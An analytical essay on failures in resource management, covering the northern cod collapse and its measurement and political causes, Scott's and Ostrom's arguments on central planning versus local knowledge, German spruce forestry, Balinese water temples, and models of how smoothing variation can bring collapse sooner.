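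In 1977 Canada extended its control of fishing to 200 nautical miles from its coast and adopted a rule for northern cod that looked very cautious. A common cautious target is F<sub>0.1</sub>, the level at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to the yield from each young fish as the first bit of fishing did. For northern cod this was a fishing mortality rate (F) of about 0.2. Canada aimed for 80 per cent of that rate, which meant catching roughly 15 per cent of the fish each year, until the spawning stock had grown to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 the scientists thought the stock had reached this size, and they moved up to F<sub>0.1</sub>.

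A fixed-fraction rule like this one can work despite an error in the assumed growth rate, but not despite an error in the stock estimate, because managers set the quota by multiplying the fraction by the number of fish they believed were there.

The department's scientists estimated that number from the catch rate of commercial trawlers and from a research ship that had surveyed the area every year since 1978. The survey always gave the lower estimate. The scientists had no good reason to trust one method more than the other, so they usually chose a stock size about halfway between.

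In 1986 the survey found far more cod than in previous years, which brought its results much closer to the trawlers' catch rates. The scientists knew that the stock could not have grown so much so fast. The water had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, and the survey had also found fewer flatfish in those years, including some species that fleets fished only lightly. So it seemed reasonable to conclude that the two earlier surveys had missed a lot of fish and that the 1986 survey was about right. The 1987 assessment put the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes.

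Two years later, with new data and a less subjective method, Baird and colleagues concluded that the 1986 survey had been a fluke. They put that year's stock at only about 60 per cent of the original estimate, so a quota meant to take 18 per cent of the fish would have taken about 30 per cent. Baird and Bishop had written the mistaken assessment themselves, which makes the paper unusually candid.

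Politics then added to the measurement problem. Under the harvest rule, the corrected estimate implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, less than half the previous quota. The government set it at 235,000 tonnes, which the scientists expected would not shrink the stock over the year. That choice was defensible if the new estimate was exactly right, but it left no room for another error.

For 1991, the scientific advisers listed three options: 100,000 tonnes, which followed the rule; 150,000, halfway between the rule and the existing quota; and 170,000, which meant fishing at twice the target rate. They also said there was no need to return to the target rate that year. The committee of officials and industry representatives that advised the minister therefore never considered the lowest option, and debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 instead. The minister chose 190,000. So it is only partly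 true that politicians overruled the science, because by 1990 the scientific committee had already accepted fishing above the target rate.

In July 1992 the government closed the commercial fishery.

### How catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks

It is natural to assume that boats will catch fewer fish per hour when there are fewer fish. Scientists often write the relationship as

catch rate = q × N<sup>b</sup>

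where N is the size of the stock and q represents how good the boats are at catching fish. If q never changes and b is 1, the catch rate is a perfect guide: half the fish means half the catch per hour. Both conditions can fail.

Skippers buy better sonar, bigger engines and better nets, which raises q, the share of the stock caught per unit of fishing effort. If boats become 10 per cent more effective each year, their catch rate almost doubles in seven years even if the stock doesn't grow. The trawlers' catch rate for northern cod more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and Baird and colleagues later attributed part of this increase to a more efficient fleet.

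The exponent b can also be well below 1, because fish gather together and skippers look for them. Suppose a stock of 1,000 kilotonnes forms 100 equally dense shoals. If it shrinks to 400 kilotonnes, it forms 40. A skipper who can still find one of those shoals fills the net as quickly as before. The offshore trawlers fished in much this way, because they worked mainly in winter, when cod had gathered to spawn. If b is 0.5, the catch rate falls by only half when the stock falls by three quarters.

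A research ship does not look for shoals, so its average catch should fall roughly in line with the stock. But most of its tows miss the shoals, and the few that hit one can raise the average for a whole year. Managers of the northern cod therefore had one steady measurement that was probably biased and one unbiased measurement that was very noisy, and taking the midpoint removed neither problem.

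Many fisheries scientists came to see this as the main lesson of the collapse. For example, *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish*, by Wiedenmann and Jensen, describes northern cod as a case in which catch rates rose while the stock declined, which inflated estimates of the stock's size when few fish were left.

Shelton (2005) tested this explanation in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*. He re-estimated the historical population using only the research surveys, compared the results with estimates that used both surveys and catch rates, and tried several relationships between catch rate and stock size. Catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the relationship scientists had assumed between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

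The timing makes this easier to believe. The 1987 estimate, which did the most damage, relied heavily on a research survey that was itself much too high, so ignoring the trawlers' catch rates would not have prevented the error. The scientists had found the error by early 1989, more than three years before the fishery closed. It is still sensible to distrust catch rates, but they explain less about this collapse than the usual account suggests.

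New England's fisheries are better evidence that wrong numbers alone can cause overfishing. Wiedenmann and Jensen compared the targets set for 15 stocks there from 2004 to 2014 with later, better-informed estimates. On average, the fleets caught 29 per cent less than the target catch, yet the share of the fish they removed was 151 per cent above target, or about two and a half times what managers intended. The catch targets were too high, mainly because scientists had overestimated how many fish there were. Wiedenmann and Jensen did not know why the errors so often went in the same direction. This happened long after the cod collapse, when scientists had newer methods and managers had a legal duty to rebuild the stocks.

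### Doubts inside the fisheries department

Some scientists had noticed the problem with the cod years before the government acted. In *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (1997), Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich described what happened to these scientists' warnings. They blamed the system, not individuals, for making it too easy for officials to suppress uncertainty. Walters had also co-written the 1993 paper.

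In November 1986 George Winters, who headed another division of the department in Newfoundland, presented a paper arguing that the assessments had overestimated the cod stock since 1977 because they relied too much on trawlers' catch rates. He also found that inshore catches tended to be low when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock. Inshore fishers had been complaining of this, while officials blamed cold water for the poor inshore catches in 1985.

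The advisory committee accepted much of his argument. It agreed that past assessments had been too high and calculated that quotas under the harvest rule should have been 30 to 70 per cent lower. But it also described the uncertainty as "not unusual" for a cod stock and repeated its earlier figures for the population's growth. At about the same time, researchers at Memorial University in Newfoundland reached similar conclusions in a review that an association of inshore fishers had paid for. The department dismissed their review as superficial and biased. The matter seemed less urgent after the autumn 1986 survey produced a high result.

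Hutchings and colleagues thought the deeper fault was the demand for a consensus. Scientists could disagree in meetings, but the documents that reached managers usually gave one view of the stock, with little indication of how wrong it might be. In 1987 a group of independent scientists concluded that the data were consistent with a twofold range in fishing mortality. A minister who saw only the middle of that range could not tell how risky a quota was.

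Their most striking example is the length of the moratorium. The government expected it to last two years and planned its income support for fishers on that basis. A graph in a press release showed the spawning stock growing more than sixfold between 1992 and 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. That would have required growth of 126 to 200 per cent a year. Estimates in the scientific literature ranged from 9 to 19 per cent, and at those rates a sixfold increase takes 10 to 20 years. In 2026, 34 years after the closure, the department's estimate of the spawning stock was still below 600,000 tonnes.

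The department was also reluctant to blame fishing. In 1995 a scientist received a written reprimand after telling a newspaper that the collapse was "simply overfishing", a view that agreed with much of the published research. That summer, officials edited a report on cod in the Gulf of St. Lawrence to remove a sentence saying that seals and environmental conditions were unlikely to be responsible for the deaths there.

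These incidents are well documented, but they happened after the northern cod had collapsed, so they can't have caused the collapse. The evidence from before 1992 shows that the committee played down doubts more than it hid them. It is also unclear how much a franker report would have changed. When the government learned in 1989 that the stock was much smaller than it had thought, it still set a quota almost twice as high as its own rule allowed.

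### What else killed the cod

The people who blamed fishing alone may have been wrong too. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model separates fishing deaths from natural mortality, which covers all other deaths. The department estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At that rate, more than nine in ten of these fish would have died within a year even without fishing. The region had been extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, had collapsed in 1991.

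If this is right, the harvest rule of 1977 might not have saved the fishery even with perfect surveys. One reason for doubt is that a model can easily count unreported catches and discarded fish as natural deaths, although this one makes some allowance for unreported catches. The department has an obvious interest in the answer, but scientists from universities and conservation groups, including Oceana and Oceans North, also took part in the review. The department now attributes the collapse of the wider ecosystem to both extreme cold and overfishing. That seems the most reasonable reading, and it means the mistaken quotas still played an important part, because a larger stock could have lost more fish before collapsing.

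Poor measurement and politics also do not explain the slow recovery well. Fishing mortality has been below 0.05, a quarter of the old target, since 2004, yet the stock remained small for many years. Since the collapse, natural causes have killed more cod than fishing has, especially when capelin were relatively scarce. If the problem had been an easily corrected measurement error, the stock should have recovered more easily.

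### The reopened fishery

By official estimates, the cod are now doing much better. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at the start of 2026 at 542,000 tonnes (95 per cent confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000), which is 2.3 times the limit below which it considers a stock to be in the "critical zone". It puts the stock in the "healthy zone", with 70 per cent probability. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* sets a quota of 59,000 tonnes. That is 55 per cent more than the year before, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026).

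Much of the official improvement in northern cod came from changes in how scientists judge the stock. Early in 2023, the campaign group Oceana (2023) wrote to the fishery's manager that the stock was at about half its limit and the quota was too high. That October, scientists extended the model back to 1954, added data on young cod and capelin, and set a new limit at 40 per cent of the stock that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) reported that, by this standard, the stock had already been above its limit in 2021. Oceans North's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023) pointed out that the estimated number of fish had hardly changed, though the group supported updating the model.

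The estimates have continued to move since then. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) and the assessment a year later give very different figures for the same past year:

| When scientists made the estimate | Year it describes | Spawning stock (kilotonnes) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023, old limit | 2022 | – | 0.53 |
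| October 2023, new limit | 2021 | – | 1.16 |
| 2025 | 2021 | 467 | 1.80 |
| 2025 | 2022 | 541 | 2.08 |
| 2026 | 2022 | 284 | 1.20 |

The estimate for 2022 fell by almost half in a single year, although the 2025 assessment had warned that the model was probably underestimating the stock. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two estimates (433 to 677 and 198 to 410) do not overlap.

The main reason for the change seems to be that the tagging data conflict with the surveys and catch reports. Scientists tag some cod and use the number of tags that fishers return to estimate how heavily the stock is fished. Fishers have recently caught more cod but have not returned more tags, which would suggest that fishing is lighter, and the stock larger, than the other data imply. The department doesn't know why tag returns haven't risen with the catch. Fishers may be reporting fewer of the tags they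 find, or the tagging may have missed northern areas where cod seem to be increasing. As an interim measure, the 2026 assessment left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards, which made the model's estimates more stable.

This lowered the estimates for recent years, so it was not a trick to make the stock look bigger. But it also changed the reported trend. In 2025 the department reported that the stock had not grown since 2017 and had a 56 to 71 per cent chance of declining over the next three years, depending on the catch. In 2026 it reported that the stock had nearly doubled since 2022. The two conclusions can't both be right, and the more encouraging one depends on excluding evidence that nobody has yet explained.

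Fisheries and Oceans Canada warns that it has also repeatedly lowered its reference points, including the limit, so the stock's status has tended to improve by more than the amount of fish would justify. Between the latest two assessments, the estimate of the current stock rose by 3 per cent, from 524,000 to 542,000 tonnes, but the ratio of the stock to the limit rose by 13 per cent.

Lowering a limit can be correct. Cod are smaller for their age than in 2015, capelin have not returned to their former numbers, and an ecosystem that produces less food probably can't support as many cod. But "healthy" then means healthy for a less productive ecosystem. The figures imply that the healthy zone now begins at about 475,000 tonnes, compared with a rebuilding target of at least 1.2 million in 1977. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different models, but someone who looked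 only at the official status would not learn that the standard had changed.

The new quota is probably not reckless. It is about 11 per cent of the estimated spawning stock, or about 18 per cent of the true stock if the estimate is as far off as the one in 1987 was. The nearest scenario in the assessment, a catch of about 64,000 tonnes a year, carries a 44 per cent chance that the stock will decline by 2029 and a 5 per cent chance that it will fall into the critical zone. Many fisheries lack a maximum harvest rate and a target stock size, but their absence matters here. Canada has not yet defined either for northern cod, though it had both in 1977.

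The politics also look familiar. In early 2024 Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) advised that the stock had not grown since 2016 and that, even with no fishing, the risk of a decline within three years was moderately high. The government reopened the commercial fishery a few months later. The stock seems to have grown since, so the decision may turn out well, but the government could not have known that at the time.

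### Sharing a river that was never there

A wrong number can also stay in use for a century after people have found the mistake. In 1922 negotiators for seven US states divided the Colorado River, giving 7.5 million acre-feet a year to each half of the basin. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) They relied on measurements from unusually wet years, so they promised more water than the river usually carries. Cities and farms then grew up around those promises, so a few wet years had the same ratchet effect as a few good years in a fishery.

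For a long time, large reservoirs made up the difference. In August 2026 the two largest, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, together held less water than at any time since engineers began to fill Lake Powell in 1963, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The states could not agree on how to share the cuts, so the federal government issued its own rules for the next two years, within a ten-year framework. The steep cuts fall on California, Arizona and Nevada. Heath (2026) reported in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* that Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet.

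The states' old agreements expired on 1 October (Winslow, 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*). Arizona sued that month, and in early November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). Better measurement would do little to end this dispute, because everyone involved already knows that the river carries less water than has been allocated on paper. They disagree about who should give up the difference.

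On this view, an AI steward should expect its estimates to be wrong, harvest less when independent measurements disagree, and show people the disagreement instead of a single number. It would also need some way to cut harvests when powerful people object, because Canada's government had the corrected cod figures for three years before it closed the fishery.

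## The view that central planners simplified what they managed

Inshore fishers in Newfoundland complained about poor cod catches several years before government scientists accepted that they had overestimated the stock. The fishers were judging from what was in their nets, without surveys or models. Some critics of central management think such episodes reveal a deeper problem than a bad estimate. They argue that a distant authority sees only what it can count, changes the system to match its counts, and stops people from using the local knowledge that had kept the system working.

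The political scientist James Scott gave the best-known version of this argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He called a forest or a village "legible" when officials can tell its condition from a map or a table without going there. Making something legible means leaving out most of its detail. Scott did not object to that in itself, but he argued that harm begins when officials have enough power to remake the forest to match the table.

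Much of what they leave out is what Scott called *metis*, a Greek word for practical skill that people gain through practice in changeable conditions. Examples include sailing, shearing sheep and riding a bicycle, which hardly anyone could learn from written instructions alone. Scott argued that formal order is always partly "parasitic on informal processes" that planners do not recognise and could not create. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, employees can bring a firm almost to a halt by doing exactly what the rulebook requires and no more.

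Scott denied that he was opposing all planning. He thought the worst disasters happened when people with great faith in comprehensive plans controlled an authoritarian state and the public was too weak to resist. One of his examples is Tanzania, where the government moved millions of farmers into planned villages in the 1970s, often far from the land they knew how to farm.

Official figures can also misrepresent the land when no one is planning a utopia. In 1980 India's government said that forest covered close to 23 per cent of the country. *Causes of Government failures in resource management*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), says this figure was the share of land that the Forest Department controlled. It calls centralised management of natural resources "an outright failure", but concedes that "a rigorous demonstration is impossible". No one can observe how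 the same forests would have fared under different managers.

### What local users can manage by themselves

Scott's argument matters more because local people do not always ruin the resources they share. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected many cases in which they had not. The anthropologist James Acheson (2011) noted that many consider her *Governing the Commons* (1990) the most important book in decades on the social science of resource management.

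One of Ostrom's cases is the fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s, members of the local cooperative worked out a list of sites, spaced so that a net at one would not block fish from reaching the next. Each September the fishers draw lots for a starting site. Every boat then moves one site east each day until January, and one site west each day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best places. The system needs little policing, because a fisher who finds another boat at his site will object. A distant ministry would have struggled to write that list. But the Alanya rules don't limit the total catch, so they would not by themselves prevent a collapse like the northern cod's.

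Acheson spent much of his career studying the lobster fishers of Maine, who defend their harbour's territory against outsiders and notch the tails of egg-bearing females before throwing them back, so that other fishers will spare them too. Rules like these control how people fish instead of how much they catch, so nobody needs to know the size of the stock. Maine's lobster catch reached record levels in the 2010s. Warmer water and a shortage of cod, which eat young lobsters, probably helped.

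Ostrom did not conclude that communities should manage everything. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Resource Governance in the American West* quotes her rejecting the idea of "a single solution to a single problem", and *Governing the Commons* includes fisheries and irrigation schemes where local users failed to organise. Some of her admirers have claimed much more than her evidence supports. For example, a free-market think tank announced one of her last lectures under the headline *Top-down government regulation of common-pool resources has failed* (Institute of Economic Affairs, 2012).

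### Planting a forest to fit the calculation

Scott's main ecological example is German scientific forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests and feared running out of wood. (*Der 'deutsche Wald' als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers* traces some of the ideas behind this forestry to works by the French forester Duhamel du Monceau, which appeared in German in the 1760s.) To work out how much they could cut each year without using up the forest, the officials had to find out how much wood it held.

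In one method Scott described, assistants walked through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail into every trunk. Foresters counted the missing nails of each colour to find the number of trees of each size. They multiplied each count by the volume of a standard tree of that size and scaled the result up to the whole forest. They also compiled yield tables, which list how much wood a stand of a given species should contain at each age.

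In the 1820s the German forester Johann Christian Hundeshagen proposed a simple formula for the yearly cut:

yearly cut = actual stock × (ideal yearly growth ÷ ideal stock)

Suppose a forest with an even spread of ages should hold 250,000 cubic metres of wood and grow by 5,000 a year. The ratio of growth to stock is 2 per cent, so if a survey finds only 200,000 cubic metres, the formula allows a cut of 4,000. This is the same kind of rule as taking 20 per cent of a fish stock each year, so these foresters had a safer method than many fisheries managers did in the twentieth century.

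The arithmetic works best when every block contains trees of one species and one age. The old forests were mixed, so over the following decades foresters cleared many of them and planted rows of Norway spruce or Scots pine. Spruce suited their aims because it is easy to plant and grows fast and straight. Villagers lost much of what they had used the old forests for, such as grazing, fodder, acorns and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the tables.

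The new forests also lacked things that the trees depended on. German foresters were among the first to notice, and they invented "forest hygiene" to make up for the losses. Cox quotes Scott's description of how foresters put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees and brought back several species of spider. They also raised ant colonies and released them in the forest, where schoolchildren looked after the nests. Scott complained that all this work went into a forest that still had only one kind of tree.

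### Did later generations of spruce grow worse?

Scott also wrote that the first generation of planted spruce grew very well because it used soil the old forest had built up, and that the second did badly. He relied on the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that pure spruce commonly dropped one or two site classes (grades of land based on how well trees grow there) within two or three generations. Plochmann put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent.

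The idea goes back to the forester Eilhard Wiedemann, who reported in 1923 that second- and third-generation spruce was growing poorly in the lower parts of Saxony. But Evans points out in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations* that only 8 per cent of the plantations had dropped two classes, mainly because foresters had planted spruce on land that did not suit it. If those plantations lost 30 per cent of their growth and the rest lost nothing, total growth would have fallen by 2.4 per cent. Young spruce in Saxony now grows more vigorously than spruce of the same age did 50 or 100 years ago.

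Evans collected similar comparisons from around the world:

| Plantation | Change between generations | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forests in the Netherlands | Second generation generally 30% faster | Not given |
| Monterey pine, South Australia | Second generation about 30% worse at first; later plantings better than the first generation | Foresters lost organic matter and let in weeds, then corrected both and planted better stock |
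| Mexican weeping pine, Swaziland (now Eswatini) | Third generation 11% more wood than the second on most soils | Foresters left branches and other debris on the ground |
| Chinese fir, China | Second generation about 10% worse, third up to 40% worse again | Foresters burned or removed debris, and soil eroded |

The Swaziland figures are especially useful because Evans measured the same plots for decades. The company there grew a single species without thinning or fertiliser and felled it every 15 to 17 years. The third generation did better despite a severe drought, though some of its trees probably came from better seed. Evans worked in plantation forestry for most of his career and might be inclined to defend it, but he also reports the Chinese losses, which are worse than anything Scott described. He notes that older studies probably exaggerate the problem because people tended to measure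 forests that already looked unhealthy.

Local people caused some of the harm. European villagers used to rake up fallen leaves and needles, often as bedding for livestock, which took nutrients out of the forest. Evans lists the end of litter raking among the reasons European forests now grow faster. Keeping this local custom would have been worse for the soil.

*Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) provides the most direct test. The study used 36 plots of pure spruce and 22 of pure beech, where foresters had measured individual trees from as early as 1870, in some cases through successive stands on the same site. Spruce stands in 2000 added wood about 10 per cent faster than stands of the same age in 1960, and beech stands about 30 per cent faster. After 1960 many stands exceeded the ranges in the old yield tables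 by 50 to 100 per cent. The tables were a simplification that stopped being true, but they underestimated growth, whereas Scott's account would suggest that they overestimated it.

Faster growth may hide a real decline in the soil. The air contains more carbon dioxide and nitrogen than it did in 1870, and the growing season is longer, which can all help trees grow. *Growth and Assemblage Dynamics of Temperate Forest Tree Species Match Physiological Resilience* reports that it is still uncertain which of these changes matters most. Spruce has gained less than beech. In *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends*, Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues (2023) estimated from a wider set of European plots that growth rose by 18 per cent for spruce and 75 per cent for beech between 1915 and 2015. But the beech stands also contained only one species, so planting a single species can't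 alone explain the difference. Scott's claim of a general decline looks wrong, though pure spruce may have harmed the soil while the changing climate more than offset the effect on growth.

### The spruce that died after 2018

Fast-growing trees can still die, and the growth studies are poorly suited to detecting this. The 2014 study left out plots damaged by storms or bark beetles, and the surveys in the 2023 study ended in 2016. In 2018, an exceptionally hot and dry summer began the worst losses German forests had suffered in decades. Spruce defend themselves against bark beetles with resin, but trees short of water produce too little of it. Warm weather also lets the beetles breed more often. The German Aerospace Center estimated from satellite images that Germany lost the trees, mostly conifers, on about 501,000 hectares between January 2018 and April 2021, almost 5 per cent of its forest.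 The national forest inventory found that spruce covered about a quarter of the forest in 2012 and about a fifth in 2022.

Conservation groups tend to blame the foresters' plantations for this, while many forest owners blame climate change. The owners are right that the drought also damaged beech and other native trees. Beetles also killed thousands of hectares of natural spruce forest in the Bavarian Forest National Park in the 1990s and 2000s. However, without planting, spruce in Germany would grow mostly in cool, wet mountains, and foresters had planted it widely in warmer, drier places.

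Most plausibly, drought started the losses and the choice of sites made them much larger. This fits Wiedemann's 8 per cent and a finding in Evans's review that pests mainly trouble introduced species where the trees do not suit the site. It supports one of Scott's points, that a remedy designed for every site will be wrong for some, but it does not show that spruce gradually wore out the land. Foresters are now looking for replacements. The Thünen Institute's *Thuenen Report 76* covers a September 2019 meeting in Dresden where tree breeders discussed how to help forest owners after the 2018 drought. Better-adapted trees would help, but planting one new variety everywhere would repeat the mistake of ignoring differences between sites.

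### Rice and water temples in Bali

Bali, in Indonesia, is a better example of planners stopping people from using local knowledge that worked. Farmers there grow rice on terraces and share water through associations called subaks. In *Priests and Programmers* (1991), the anthropologist Stephen Lansing described how subaks along the same river agreed on planting dates at water temples, which outsiders had thought were purely religious.

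The dates matter because farmers want both fewer pests and enough water, and these goals conflict. If all the fields in a large area lie fallow at the same time, rats and insects have nothing to eat and most of them die. But if every farmer plants in the same week, they all need the most water at the same time, and there isn't enough for those downstream. If each subak plants on its own schedule, water demand is spread out, but pests can always move to a field with food. The best arrangement is for groups of neighbouring subaks to plant together and for different groups to take turns. This arrangement also gives upstream farmers a reason to share water, because if they took all they wanted, their downstream neighbours would plant at other times and pests would move from those fields to theirs.

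In the 1970s the Indonesian government promoted new rice varieties as part of the Green Revolution, a campaign to raise harvests in poorer countries with new seeds, fertiliser and pesticides. Officials encouraged Balinese farmers to plant as often as they could and ignore the temple schedules. Harvests rose at first, but within a few years local officials were reporting chaos in the water supply and pest outbreaks. Many farmers later returned to planting together. Cox, who uses Bali as an example of poor ecological fit, adds that the new methods were also poorly suited to the soil.

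In a 1993 paper, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer tested the explanation by simulating 172 subaks on two rivers. Harvests were highest when subaks planted together in groups about the size of those the temples coordinated, and lower when every subak acted alone or all of them planted at once. When the simulated subaks copied whichever neighbour had the best harvest, they soon formed groups much like the real ones. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich objected that the simulation left out the kings, colonial officials and state agencies that had shaped Balinese irrigation for centuries. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the temple system arose by copying alone, but it doesn't affect the explanation of why planting together controls pests.

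The planners went wrong partly because they counted harvests per field but did not measure how one field's schedule affected the next. The reason for the temple schedule is easy to write down, unlike many kinds of metis (practical knowledge). The planners could have learned that reason by asking why the farmers followed the schedule.

### Cox's four paths

Scott's argument overlaps with Holling and Meffe's account of how control makes ecosystems fragile, and with Acheson's 2006 review, which covers top-down "scientific" management among other kinds of failure. Cox combined the three works into one theory with four causal paths so that researchers could test each step.

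The enabling path consists of the conditions that let a bad plan go ahead. An authority, whether a government or a company, has much more power than the people affected, its experts gain professionally from recommending a certain kind of solution, and the system is more complicated than they think.

In the next path, which Cox calls "panacea", the authority applies one remedy everywhere. It adds something new that does not fit local conditions, such as spruce in a warm lowland or a rice schedule set without regard for the neighbours. Scott and Acheson gave this much more attention than Holling and Meffe, who wrote little about it.

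In the suppression path, the plan reduces the system's resilience by removing something it needed. Scott's version depends less on disturbances than Holling and Meffe's, so a forest without its birds, ants and fallen wood should decline even in good years. The growth records are evidence against Scott's version for German spruce, but they are little evidence either way about Holling and Meffe's.

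The last path is lock-in, in which managers treat each symptom separately, as the German foresters did with their nesting boxes, and each treatment makes it easier to put off changing the policy.

Cox also reports an argument against the suppression path, which is that managing for one target can protect everything the target depends on. US conservation law often works this way, because saving a single endangered species may require saving its whole habitat. A single number is therefore most dangerous when a manager can raise it while destroying other things that matter, as a forester can with timber.

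The theory is plausible, but the three works it combines mostly explain failures. They can't show how often central management fails, because that would also require counting its successes. For example, the lingcod fishery off the US Pacific coast recovered under a federal plan with a numerical target. New Brunswick's current budworm programme is also centralised and technical, and it has worked so far.

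Cox's most important point is that, even if the whole theory is right, it does not follow that small, local or private managers who control less would do better. With no control at all, people may overuse whatever they share. Every manager also has to simplify, since an agency that tried to measure everything would run out of money before it could act.

Local users also get locked in. Cox cites his and others' research on farmers sharing groundwater in Colorado's San Luis Valley and on a fishing village in the Dominican Republic. He concluded that such communities, despite their local knowledge, are "perfectly capable" of choosing technical fixes that don't address the real problem. Private owners don't automatically do better. A timber company has as much reason as a ministry to see a forest only as timber, and as Scott himself wrote, "The state has no monopoly on utilitarian simplifications."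 Governments often impose private ownership too, with a simple story about why it will work everywhere.

### The economists' version of the argument

Economists had a similar dispute decades earlier. From the 1920s, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that a central authority could not run an economy efficiently, while socialists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought it could. Lange proposed that planners set prices by trial and error, raising the price of a good when it ran short and lowering it when it piled up, until supply matched demand. Hayek replied that conditions change constantly and no single institution could keep track of the decisions of millions of people.

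Hayek objected partly that central planning required too much calculation, but computers have weakened that objection, as Lange argued in 1967. Hayek also objected that much of the relevant knowledge belongs to people who use it without ever reporting it, and faster calculation does not help with information that planners never receive. Scott's point about metis is similar, though he tried to keep his distance from Hayek's politics.

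Salliou and Stritih (2023), in *In complexity we trust*, apply the debate to ecosystems. They argue that managers, like socialist planners, have often simplified a system to make it predictable, and that they should instead protect the conditions under which it can organise itself. Often this means doing less. Salliou and Stritih cite evidence that tropical forests recover faster and more successfully when people let them regrow than when people plant trees, and they doubt the value of promises such as the European Union's plan to plant three billion trees by 2030. They are also sceptical of global maps that rank places for restoration, since these tend to ignore the people who live there. (The comparison between regrowth and planting may be unfair, because people are more likely to plant where trees are not coming back by themselves.)

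Salliou and Stritih accept that some ecosystems need help. If a patch of forest is too isolated for seeds to reach it, planting trees can restart its recovery, much as a government might break up a monopoly to restore competition. They also acknowledge that markets have prices, while species respond to physical, chemical and biological signals that are harder to monitor. They think this strengthens their case, because a planner would find an ecosystem even harder to follow than an economy.

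But the difference also weakens the analogy. Prices carry information about what people want, and a firm that makes things nobody wants will usually close. Nothing comparable steers an ecosystem towards a state that people would choose. Grassland that mesquite has taken over still organises itself, but ranchers have to clear the trees if they want grass. Hayek's argument is a good reason to doubt detailed plans for an ecosystem, but a much weaker reason to expect a good result from leaving it alone.

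If Scott and Ostrom are right, an AI steward should avoid imposing one plan everywhere and leave local people with enough authority and practice to run things without the steward. It should treat their objections to its plans as evidence that it has failed to measure something, even if they cannot express those objections in numbers.

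## Does reducing variation cause collapse?

We can't tell from New Brunswick's forests whether controlling natural variation makes an ecosystem fragile, because researchers still disagree about why budworm outbreaks end. In a model, researchers can change how conditions vary from year to year, leave almost everything else alone, and see whether the system collapses sooner. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) did this with models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*.

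The question is whether variation affects the boundaries of the safe operating space, the range of conditions within which a system is unlikely to cross a known threshold. Managers who stay within fixed boundaries can reduce variation as much as people like. But if reducing variation shrinks the safe space, a level of pollution that used to be safe may become unsafe without increasing.

Each simulation included an imaginary manager who offset recent shocks to reduce swings over a few years. People most want to be rid of swings on this timescale because they disrupt the plans of businesses, agencies and elected politicians.

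### A lake, a fishery and a rangeland

Phosphorus from sewage and farms feeds algae, and some of it builds up in a lake's sediment. In the model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, the water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter the lake each year. Above 1.84 grams, the lake settles into a murky state with algal blooms. At inputs in between, phosphorus moves in cycles between the sediment and the water.

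Those limits assume a constant load. Carpenter and colleagues then let the load vary at random and had a sewage plant operator release slightly more or less phosphorus to counter recent shocks. This reduced swings in water quality that lasted less than about six years but enlarged slower ones. The lake spent less time in the clear state and left it at a lower average load.

Slow swings are more dangerous than fast ones because bad years add up. Take the one-equation fishery again, with a quota of 90 kilotonnes, a stable stock of 658 and a threshold of 342. Suppose a bad year kills an extra 40 kilotonnes of fish and a good year adds 40. If good and bad years alternate, the stock stays between about 618 and 678. If ten bad years come in a row, it falls to about 324, which is below the threshold, so an average year can no longer bring it back. The shocks are the same size in both cases but come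 in a different order. Engineers call a series of shocks "white" if fast and slow swings are equally strong and "red" if slow swings dominate.

The fish model has two stable states, one with many fish and one with few. As in the one-equation fishery, heavier fishing brings the state with many fish closer to its threshold. Carpenter and colleagues tried two kinds of smoothing. In the first, the manager smoothed the environmental shocks, which made them redder (more of their variation was slow), and the population collapsed at a lower fishing pressure than without smoothing. This test isolates the effect of smoothing, but few real managers can control environmental shocks, as the paper acknowledges. In the second, the manager adjusted each year's catch to keep it steady, which real managers often do. The population again collapsed at a lower fishing pressure, but the average catch also rose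 slightly, so ordinary overfishing may have caused some of the harm.

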